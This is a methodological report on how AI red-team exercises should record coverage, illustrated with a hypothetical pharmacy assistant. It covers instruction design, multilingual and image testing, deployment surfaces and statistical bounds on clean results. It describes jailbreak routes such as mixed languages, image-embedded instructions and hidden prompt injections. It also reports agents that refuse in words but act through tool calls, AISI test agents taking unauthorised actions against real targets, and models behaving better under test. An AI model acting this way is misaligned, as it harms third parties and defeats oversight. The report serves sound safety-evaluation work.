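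Red-team instructions can differ greatly. Anthropic's 2022 instructions were to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisers have named a risk area and its subcategories. Two exercises could therefore test the same system for the same kind of harm with almost entirely different instructions. Feffer and colleagues could study only public reports, some of which mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

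The simulated attacks used five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each one for three risk domains (autonomy, physical and psychological harm) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed added a request for instructions on making the poison ricin.

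This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. The same language model wrote 100 attack prompts for each set and refined them with a fixed method. The researchers used the prompts against five target models, for 45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attacks. Another model graded each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. After discarding cases where a model failed to respond properly, the researchers analysed the remaining 20,812 attacks.

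| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages for level of detail combine opposite patterns. As the instructions became more specific, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7%, and this rise accounts for the whole rebound in the average.

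For one target, GLM-5.2, the success rate on physical harm was 13.9% with the broadest instructions and about 5% with the more specific ones, apparently because naming a grave harm triggered refusals. A team that saw only the 5% figure could conclude that the model was safer than it was.

The choice of risk domain mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change of domain multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Both effects are moderate, and all the factors in the statistical model together explained only about 10% of the variation in outcomes.

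The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on detail. The researchers assigned the risk domain and level of detail themselves, but each set of instructions kept whatever examples and definitions its original had. Only two of the five originals contained examples, and only two contained definitions, so some other feature of those originals may have caused the difference.

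Using automated attackers let the researchers vary only the instructions, which would have been hard with people, but it also limits how far the results apply to human testers. The five originals were all written for people, but a language model carried them out, and language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording. A person can get bored, draw on personal experience or ignore an instruction that seems foolish. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's own exercises, concludes that automation can help cover more risks but that the human element remains crucial.

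The main experiment used one attacking model and one grader. The patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a proprietary frontier model, first as attacker and then as target, so they are less likely to be due to one weak model. Feffer and colleagues still say that simulations are no substitute for research with people.

The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different harms the attackers found, so it is better evidence that instructions change the success rate than that they change coverage. Either way, an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", as the researchers put it.

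The instructions should therefore accompany the marked list. Where publishing their exact text would help attackers, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing them along the thirteen dimensions instead.

### Drift in open-ended exercises

Telling testers to look for anything harmful can still leave blind spots, because testers drift towards harms that are familiar or easy to produce. Payment can make this worse. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, some paid online workers reused one template, which asked for an insulting term for some group, with the term starting with a given letter. By changing the group and the letter, they could complete more tasks an hour, with little thought about whether the attacks were useful.

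Weidinger and colleagues compared the subjects that different exercises covered. They took up to 4,000 conversations each from Anthropic's exercise, a public event at the hacking conference DEF CON, their own STAR exercise, and real conversations that users had flagged because a system behaved badly. They then used software to sort the conversations into twenty groups by subject.

More than half of the conversations in Anthropic's exercise fell into three groups: help with malicious acts; creative writing and sexual content; and crime. At DEF CON, the three largest groups were refusals and questions about AI training; personal and financial data; and passwords. Weidinger and colleagues note that both exercises clustered in areas their organisers had not described as key targets.

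About 30% of the flagged conversations concerned advice and recommendations, compared with roughly 0.5% of Anthropic's conversations and 0.4% of DEF CON's. This gap matters for the pharmacy because its assistant mostly gives advice.

This comparison used existing datasets and was not a controlled test. The exercises targeted different models, and the sorting may have reflected writing style as well as subject. The comparison is good evidence that open exercises concentrate on certain subjects, but it cannot show how much of that concentration the instructions caused.

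### Recording what testers were free to try

An open exercise has no assigned areas, so the team has to work out afterwards which ones it covered. It can do this by matching every attempt, successful or not, to an area on the published list. If it counted only harmful outputs, an area where 200 attacks failed would look the same as one that nobody tried.

Suppose the pharmacy had told its six testers to find anything harmful. Of the same 1,230 attempts, 700 might have been about controlled drugs, 380 about getting the assistant to insult people and 150 about dosing, with none about customer records or vaccines. The pharmacy should mark those last two areas as excluded, with the reason "open to testers, no attempts". Readers will then know that nobody decided against testing them or lacked the means to. The pharmacy can fix the problem in its next exercise by assigning each area to someone.

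An area with a handful of attempts is "partly tested", and the entry should give the number of attempts. It also helps to ask testers why they avoided an area. They may have thought it was off limits, or decided without trying that an attempt would fail.

A sample of the log can't support a claim of "no attempts". Reviewers tagged about 3% of the data from Anthropic's exercise, which is reasonable for finding the most common harms. But if the pharmacy tagged a random 3% of its log, it would have about a 54% chance of missing all 20 attempts in an area that had 20. To report "no attempts", someone has to go through the whole log, though software can do the first pass.

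### Narrow and open instructions

STAR gave its testers narrow instructions. Software wrote separate instructions for each conversation by combining up to five elements: a rule the tester should try to make the model break, how aggressive to be, a type of use, a topic for the tester to choose, and, where relevant, a demographic group to target. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way. The organisers paid them for their time, so they had no reason to rush.

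The testers covered the subjects their instructions specified. Gender bias, racism and medical topics were the three largest, and made up about 56% of the STAR conversations in the comparison, slightly more concentrated than in Anthropic's exercise. So the narrow instructions did not spread the testing more widely across subjects, but they let the organisers choose which subjects it concentrated on. Such instructions also make comparisons between exercises fairer. Using them, Weidinger and colleagues found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

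Narrow instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest giving them the instructions as a starting point instead of a requirement. Testers can also keep only a limited number of conditions in mind at once. If the organisers leave a risk out of the instructions, testers who follow them closely won't find it. Only about 1% of the conversations in STAR covered advice and recommendations.

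Open instructions can help testers find harms that the organisers never imagined, such as the voice imitation in GPT-4o. The simulated attacks offer some support for open instructions, since broad wording succeeded more often for autonomy and physical harm. Feffer and colleagues (2024) had already warned that instructions can be too broad as well as too narrow.

In a coverage statement, it is safer to call a risk "tested" if testers had narrow instructions, because these assign attempts to the risk before anyone knows which attacks will work. Open testing is better for filling in the "Other" line. The pharmacy could give each tester a fixed number of attempts on each listed harm, then leave the last two days for open testing. Keeping separate logs would prevent many easy successes on the final afternoon from changing the attack success rate for the assigned areas.

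## Recording untested languages, modalities and deployment surfaces

The pharmacy chain tested for leaks of customer records only in typed English on its website. This gap matters because, in studies from 2025 and 2026, safety often did not carry over from one language, modality or deployment surface to another. Systems were sometimes safer and sometimes less safe after a switch, so the pharmacy can't make up for the missing tests by assuming that Vietnamese is a little less safe than English.

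### Why English results do not carry over

Tests for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The brief also reports that safety training in other languages is rare. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 spoken languages.

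Attackers can pick whichever language a model handles least safely. An English-only test may also underestimate what attackers can learn from a model, because some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages.

The Forum treats culture as a separate problem from language. In a country with weak controls on biological materials, for example, an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help. The pharmacy has a milder version of this problem. A Polish-speaking customer may ask about a painkiller brand sold only in Poland, and translating English dosing questions would not test that.

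Nobody yet knows whether failures outside English come from the model, from the separate classifiers that screen requests and replies, or both. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Southeast Asian languages, notes that developers designed most existing safeguards primarily for English. An assistant's underlying model might therefore behave equally well in English and Vietnamese while its classifiers miss harmful Vietnamese text. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

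The brief summarises industry practice and reports no experiment of its own, but it draws on two studies that measured the differences. The first, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), describes a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two models in ten languages. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts across five categories of harm, and human annotators decided whether each reply was acceptable.

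On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10–15% of it. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. The pharmacy tested customer records only in English, so it may have tested privacy risk in one of the assistant's weaker languages.

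The second study makes the direction of the gap even harder to predict. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) put 315 prompts, each in ten languages, to 61 configurations of models from five developers and collected ten replies each time, about 1.9 million in all. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

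Many of those 22 configurations are the same model at different settings, so they are not independent evidence. Sixteen are versions of Grok, four of DeepSeek and two of Claude. The researchers also checked whether Grok seemed safer in other languages only because it hadn't understood the question. They found that it had failed to understand in just 2.2% of cases, too few to explain the gap.

A different attack can reverse the pattern. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that under one attack Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe replies 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese, which they singled out as an extreme case. Still, it shows why a team can't assume that a language gap measured with one set of prompts will hold for a different set.

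The gap can also vary between models from one company. *A Multilingual Red Teaming–Driven Safety Analysis of LLMs* (Pandeiro, Cabarrão and Moniz, 2026) compared English and Portuguese on GPT-4o and four models from Unbabel, a translation company that employs two of the three researchers. Each model received up to 170 requests per language, and a person judged the replies. GPT-4o gave 19 inappropriate replies in English and 20 in Portuguese, a difference that could easily be chance. One of Unbabel's models gave 16 in English and 34 in Portuguese, so its share of appropriate replies was 10.9 percentage points lower in Portuguese.

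### What to record about a language

"Spanish: tested" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. The pharmacy's fuller entry might look like this.

| What to record | The pharmacy's entry for Spanish |
|---|---|
| Dialect and script | Mexican Spanish only |
| Risk areas | Dosing only |
| Source of the prompts | Machine translation of 30 English prompts; none written in Spanish |
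| Check on the prompts | A fluent speaker read all 30 |
| Judge of the replies | An English speaker using machine translation |
| Attempts | One per prompt |
| Mixed languages | Not tested |

Dialect and script matter most where speakers write in very different ways. In the joint exercise, Canada's team wrote its Cantonese prompts in the Hong Kong dialect with traditional Chinese characters. Machine translation kept drifting into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to edit the output heavily. The team also judged replies by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts useless as tests, including one about the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016.

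The Cantonese test also covered fewer risks than the exercise as a whole. It used 148 prompts on private information, sensitive information and intellectual property, and none on crime or on jailbreaking, where safeguards were weakest overall. A reader who saw only "ten languages, five categories of harm" would assume that someone had tested jailbreaking in Cantonese.

Readers need to know how prompts were translated, because a bad translation can turn an attack into a harmless question. Native speakers rated 945 of Zhang and colleagues' translated prompts and found that 11% were poor or had notable problems. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and a safe reply to that prompt is no evidence that the model would refuse to help a car thief. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder or easier particular prompts became in another language,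 so bad translations do not account for the general pattern.

An accurate translation can fail too. The native speakers reviewed 30 accurately translated prompts with unusually large differences between languages, and found that 12 relied on an idea foreign to the target culture or had lost some of their threat. The sample is small, but the result supports the Frontier Model Forum's preference for prompts that native speakers write from scratch.

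In the joint exercise, a language model and human annotators both judged the replies. They disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway, which the automated judge accepted. In Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the gap from English that the exercise was meant to measure.

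The entry should state whether fluent speakers judged the outputs, and in which languages. Zhang and colleagues used an automated judge and had people check a sample of its decisions. Native speakers checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali samples, while the evaluators used Google Translate for the other non-English languages. A clinic with Thai patients can therefore trust the Thai results more than a clinic with Korean patients can trust the Korean ones.

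Fluent judges also notice things that a translation hides. Pandeiro and colleagues gave credit for real help relevant to speakers of the language, such as a suicide helpline number. If the pharmacy's assistant gave a Polish-speaking customer the number of a helpline where nobody spoke Polish, an English-speaking tester reading a translation would probably count the reply as good.

The number of attempts per prompt matters more in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues found that replies were less consistent in languages with little training data, so the same prompt could produce a safe answer on one try and an unsafe one on the next. The pharmacy made one attempt per prompt in Spanish and should record that as a known limitation.

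Testing Spanish and English separately doesn't cover sentences that mix the two. Bilingual customers often write such sentences, and attackers do so on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum lists mixed languages and alternative scripts among the known ways to get past safety filters.

A multilingual safety score may measure how well a model judges text supplied to it rather than how safely it answers. In the evaluation by Ma and colleagues, which covered 18 languages, including Polish, GPT-5.2 scored 77.5% for "multilingual safety" on a test of whether models could judge if prompts and replies were safe. The score is useful to a company that wants GPT-5.2 to moderate content in Polish, but it can't replace the pharmacy's missing Polish tests.

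A team may leave out a language for reasons specific to that language. The pharmacy has no Polish-speaking tester, but it could hire one. Testing a model on weapons topics requires people who are fluent in the language and expert in the field, and few people are both. Export controls may restrict who can see the prompts, and sending them to an outside translation service could leak dangerous details. The Forum describes all three of these obstacles to weapons testing, and a team that met one should name it.

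### Text results and image results

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, tested whether four models trained to refuse a typed request would also refuse it when it came with a picture. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote 726 prompts in matched pairs, with one prompt combining text and an image and the other using the same attack strategy in text alone.

The four models produced 2,904 replies. Seventeen annotators rated them on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", without knowing which model had replied or whether the prompt had contained an image.

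| Model | Text only | Text with image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14% | 7% |
| Pixtral 12B | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 45% |
| All four | 35% | 31% |

Images made attacks less effective against three of the models, though the researchers had expected the opposite, and considerably more effective against Qwen VL Plus. A text-only exercise would have overstated the danger of image prompts for GPT-4o and understated it for Qwen VL Plus. These differences barely show in the averages for all four models, 35% and 31%.

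These rates match the share of ratings above "not at all harmful", so a "mildly harmful" rating counts towards success. Counting only the two most severe ratings lowers the rates but does not change the pattern. GPT-4o falls to about 15% for text and 3% with images, and Qwen VL Plus falls to about 17% for text and 24% with images.

The red-teamers wrote only single-message prompts in US English, and the researchers accessed the models only through APIs, in May and June 2025. The study is good evidence that the effect of adding an image depends on the model, but we can't use it to predict the effect for the newer models developers have released since then.

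Microsoft's red team found the opposite of the GPT-4o result. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes a model that usually refused to help with illegal activity when testers typed the request but often complied when the instructions were in an image. This is a single case with no reported success rate, but it shows that a model can do well on text tests and still have a serious weakness in image input.

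In January 2026, Ma and colleagues published an evaluation of seven newer models, with separate scores for text, text with images, and image generation. All five models tested with both text and image attacks scored higher with images. GPT-5.2, for instance, gave safe replies to 54% of the text attacks and 97% of the attacks that included images.

The scores do not establish that GPT-5.2 is safer with images than with text, because the text and image tests used different sets of attacks. The text score came from 30 kinds of attack, some of them long conversations in which the attacker adapted to each reply. Unlike Ford and colleagues, Ma and colleagues did not match the prompts in pairs, so the difference could reflect the attacks as much as the modality. A coverage statement with separate scores for each modality should specify whether the attacks were the same.

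### Recording inputs and outputs separately

The other two models that Ma and colleagues tested, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, generate images from written requests. Under attack, they produced safe results 54% and 20% of the time respectively. These tests covered harmful images that a model may generate from text, whereas the GPT-5.2 tests covered harmful text that it may write in response to an image. A report that says only "Images: tested" could mean either kind of test.

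A team can avoid the confusion by listing each pairing of input and output that its product allows.

| Input | Output | The pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Text | Tested |
| Photo with a typed question | Text | Not tested: testing tools handle only text |
| Photo alone | Text | Not tested: same reason |
| Voice | Speech | Not tested: same reason |

Photos have two rows, one for photos with text and one for photos alone, because these are different tests. Ford and colleagues always paired images with text, and they note that image-only attacks may expose different weaknesses.

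For voice, the entry should also explain how speech reaches the model. Some products turn speech into text, pass the text to the model, and use other software to read its answer aloud. Microsoft's team built a system like this from a language model and ordinary speech tools while studying automated scams. If the pharmacy's assistant works the same way, its typed tests give some evidence of how the model will answer, but nobody has checked whether the software transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty". If the model processes the sound itself, typed tests are even weaker evidence. For example, the voice imitation that testers found in GPT-4o could not have appeared in a text-only test.

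### Why the same model behaves differently on different surfaces

Customers always use a model as part of a larger system. On the pharmacy's website, the model first receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company writes and customers don't see. The website may also add memory of earlier conversations, web search or a filter. A clinic that connects through the programming interface might write its own system prompt and have none of these additions.

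*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT on safety benchmarks that compared its web interface with its programming interface, both with and without web search. The researchers kept the differences in system prompts and moderation because they wanted to test each version as customers get it. They call the two interfaces "modalities" rather than deployment surfaces, so a coverage statement should define what it means by "modality".

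Testers often prefer the programming interface because it lets them send thousands of prompts automatically. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), another audit of chatbots, calls research through chat interfaces difficult and costly, but points out that the programming interface "isn't what people using AI chatbots encounter". In a chat, people exchange many messages, and the system may remember earlier ones.

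Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found that, on average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the programming interface than through the chatbot, and repeated tests agreed with each other 2.1 points more often. For ChatGPT, the difference between the two surfaces was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both were tested through the programming interface.

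These figures measure accuracy and consistency, so they don't show that one surface is safer than the other. The researchers tried to remove the difference between the surfaces by varying the system prompt, the sampling settings (which control how random the replies are) and the reasoning settings, but none of these changes reliably worked. The pharmacy therefore couldn't paste its website's system prompt into the programming interface, run its attacks there and report that it had tested the website.

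*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that applications built on the same model may be vulnerable to very different attacks. A clinic's software could therefore have weaknesses that a website built on the same model lacks. Testers who ignore a product's databases and input filters will probably miss some of its weaknesses.

### Agents that refuse in words and act anyway

An agent acts through tool calls, which are commands a model sends to other software. Most safety tests check whether a model refuses a harmful request in its text. Two studies from 2026 found that these refusals poorly predict what the model does with its tools.

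*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through tool calls. Even with stronger safety instructions in the system prompt, 219 such cases remained across the six models. This is a count, not a rate, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat and tool use with 2,304 prompts. In the worst cases, models made unsafe tool calls for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The study also examined the internal workings of five models and found that in four of them, the signal behind refusals in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring that signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so weakened refusal does not explain the whole problem.

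Suppose the pharmacy lets its assistant place orders. A tester asks for a controlled drug without a prescription, and the assistant replies that it can't help with that but places the order anyway. Anyone who read only the conversation would record a refusal. The pharmacy's report therefore needs to state whether testers checked the log of tool calls as well as the conversation.

It should also separate attempted actions from completed ones. Cartagena and Teixeira added rules that software enforces while an agent runs. The rules reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden tool calls. If the pharmacy's ordering system blocks every illegal order, a report of "no illegal orders placed" would be true even if the assistant kept trying to place them.

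### The settings to record

The statement needs to name the deployment surface and give the settings that applied during the tests, because a website can change from one week to the next.

| Setting | The pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and dates | The developer's full version name; 2–13 March 2026 |
| System prompt | Version 3; version 4 for the repeat dosing tests |
| Tools | Customer-record lookup on; order lookup off |
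| Internet access | Off |
| Safeguards | The developer's filters and the pharmacy's own filter on |
| Limits on each attempt | Ten messages per conversation |

The dates matter even when the version has a name. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, developers make many updates silently, so a model can change while its name stays the same. If the pharmacy can't find out whether the model changed during its two weeks of testing, it should record that uncertainty as a known limitation.

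Tools and internet access affect what a model can do, and developers' claims about a model sometimes assume it has them. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model can find previously unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". A test without those tools would be weak evidence against that claim. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI adds that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

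The last row is easy to forget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far several models could get in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It varied how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, each model could use. The models got further as the budget grew, up to the largest one tested, 100 million tokens. If AISI had stopped at 10 million, it would have reported lower capabilities. Similarly, a red team that stops after ten messages may miss an attack that would have worked on the eleventh.

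### What AISI's tests show about safeguards

Whether safeguards were on can change what a result means. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's report, *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, explains that to measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

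In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran 35 times, took the other two in a single run. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that is not the chance that a paying customer's agent will behave this way. AISI says its test conditions do not reflect how developers offer these models to the public. The filters might have stopped some of the actions, and without internet access the agents could not have reached anybody outside. Because AISI changed both settings together, the results don't separate their effects.

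AISI also discloses that in a number of runs, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope, and that the agents had no specific instruction against using the internet in this way. These conditions don't fully explain the result, since agents also went beyond their task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Scientific American reported the internet access, the disabled filters and the faulty prompts, so its readers could see that this was not an ordinary use of the models.

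The same change of setting affects clean results. If the pharmacy tests its assistant with all filters on and finds nothing harmful, it has some evidence about the product its customers use, but it can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the reply.

| | Testers found harmful output | Testers found none |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | Users of the product could get the same output | The product withstood these attempts; the model alone might not have |
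| Safeguards off | The model can produce the output; the safeguards might stop it | The model withstood these attempts without help |

Running the same attempts in both conditions is the best way to find out which part failed, and the Frontier Model Forum's advice to test the model and the product separately amounts to the same thing. The pharmacy may not be able to do this. AISI could switch off the filters because developers trust it as a testing partner, but an ordinary customer may not get that access.

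In that case, the model without its filters is an exclusion due to lack of access. This exclusion matters to the partner clinics, whose connection may not pass through the same filters as the website. The pharmacy could tell them: "We ran every test with the developer's filters and our own switched on. We have not tested the assistant without either of them."

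## What a clean result shows and what it leaves open

The pharmacy's testers typed 400 English requests meant to extract customer records from the website assistant, and none worked. This result makes a high harm rate unlikely, but a low rate could easily have produced the same result. How much the result rules out depends on how many attempts the testers made and how they chose them.

### The highest harm rate that fits a clean result

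Let p be the harm rate, the chance that one attempt produces a harmful output. One attempt is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which testers would get a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n attempts, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound once n is above 30 or so, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 400 attempts, the bound is about 0.75%. For the pharmacy's 30 Spanish attempts, the exact bound is 9.5%.

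The 95% means that if the true harm rate were above 0.75%, fewer than one in 20 such exercises would come out clean. The chance that the rate is below 0.75% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what else the reader knows about the assistant.

Medical researchers face the same problem in small trials. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for a trial in which no patient has the side effect under study. In their example, up to 31% of patients lose some hearing after initial doses of a cancer drug. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. The rate could still be well above zero, and Carter and Woolson explicitly warn against inferring that the treatment is harmless.

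A low bound can also allow a lot of harm once a product has many users. If one in 1,000 attempts causes a leak, the pharmacy's 400 attempts would miss it about 67% of the time, but 100,000 similar attempts after launch would produce about 100 leaks.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) show how to learn more from prompts that seem to fail. They estimate the probability that each prompt will produce the harmful behaviour, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test to the riskiest in a much larger deployment. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method only works if test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so the pharmacy could not use it to forecast Vietnamese results from English ones.

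### Why red-team attempts strain the formula

The formula is exact if the attempts are random draws from the population the claim is about, the attempts are independent, and the testers recognise every harmful output. Red-team exercises rarely meet all three conditions.

Testers choose prompts they think will work rather than sampling them at random. *Comparison requires valid measurement* treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that is meaningful only for specified attacker goals, methods and resources. Without that specification, nobody can say which harm rate the 0.75% limit applies to. The true rate is probably far lower for ordinary customers who aren't trying to steal records, and it could be far higher for an attacker who knows a method the testers didn't.

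The paper also notes that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", an example of bad behaviour with no claim about its frequency. One leaked record would prove that the assistant can leak records, but 400 failed attempts leave the question open.

Repeating one prompt 400 times is a different test from trying 400 prompts once each. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to a single prompt and found no harmful ones at one setting for output randomness and four at a higher setting. A bound from such a test applies only to that prompt at that setting.

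They also developed a way to find harmful replies that ordinary sampling misses. Their program searches the possible continuations of a reply, favours those that seem to lead to harm, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The total can't exceed the true harm rate for that prompt, so it can show that the rate is above zero even when a sample was clean. The search needs access to the model's internal workings, which a customer like the pharmacy would not normally have.

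Attempts also cluster, because each tester has favourite methods. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on a platform of AI security challenges. The median participant made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698, or about 18% of the total. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate AI agents through instructions hidden in emails, web pages and code. They report that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and that people could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another.

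Kaur gives a standard correction for clustering, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If the pharmacy's six testers split the 400 attempts equally, a correlation of 0.02 makes the attempts worth about 173 independent ones and raises the bound to 1.7%. A correlation of 0.1 makes them worth about 53 and raises the bound to 5.5%.

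These are rough figures, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that handles the clustering directly. Estimating the correlation is a harder problem, because a clean exercise contains no failures to estimate it from. The pharmacy would have to take the correlation from an earlier exercise or assume a value, and it should disclose which.

Finally, testers may miss harm that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of "zero events" how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. If the pharmacy's reviewers would recognise only 80% of leaks, the 0.75% bound applies only to leaks they would notice. The bound for all leaks is 0.75% divided by 0.8, or about 0.9%.

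### How far a clean result should shift belief

A reader may care less about the highest possible harm rate than about whether a product is safer than some alternative, such as last year's version. Kaur's July 2026 preprint addresses that question. Kaur, the sole author, works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company.

The calculation uses a likelihood ratio: the chance of a clean result if the model has the higher of two harm rates, divided by the chance if it has the lower one. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means that it strongly favours the lower rate. For n independent prompts, the ratio is

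[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n

Kaur applies it to 520 prompts, the number in the public benchmark AdvBench. For harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. The last column of the table shows how that ratio would change the beliefs of a reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely.

| Harm rates compared | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Belief in the higher rate, starting from 50% |
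|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

The same clean benchmark result is therefore strong evidence about a common harm but almost worthless as evidence about a rare one. Kaur uses the point about common harms to reject the view that safety benchmarks are close to useless.

The earlier figure of 299 prompts comes from solving the upper-bound formula for the number of clean attempts that puts the bound just below 1%. For a harm rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 3,000 prompts. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 requires 458 clean prompts.

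Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and decades old, and that the harm rates are assumptions. A team can use the results to work out how many prompts it would need to support a claim, but not how often any real model causes harm.

### Whether a better attack needs fewer trials

Kaur also argues that a team can use a more discriminating attack instead of many prompts. Suppose an expert's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.11, and a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe should now put that chance at 10%. Kaur calculates that it would take roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts to shift belief as far if an unsafe model's harm rate were 0.1% and an acceptable model's were 0.05%.

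The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on the gap between the campaign's success rates against unsafe and acceptable models. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, it would fail 0.67 times as often against unsafe models as against acceptable ones, so a failure would be only weak evidence that a model is acceptable. Readers can't tell from an attack success rate alone how well a campaign separates the two.

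The probability theory is sound and supports the common-sense view that a few days with a skilled attacker can be worth more than thousands of stock prompts. But the saving depends on knowing the two success rates, and Kaur chose 90% and 10% purely for illustration.

To measure the first rate, a team has to run the whole campaign repeatedly against a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. Suppose the campaign succeeds in nine runs out of ten. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as low as about 61%. At that rate, a failed campaign against the real product would lower a 50% belief that it has the weakness to about 30%, rather than the 10% implied by a 90% success rate. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because the team first needs models it knows are acceptable.

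A better attack therefore reduces the number of trials on the product but adds trials on the controls. A large developer could spread that extra work over many releases, but the pharmacy, with one product and two weeks, probably could not. If models behave better when they detect a test, the campaign's success rate on the control would also overstate its power against the product.

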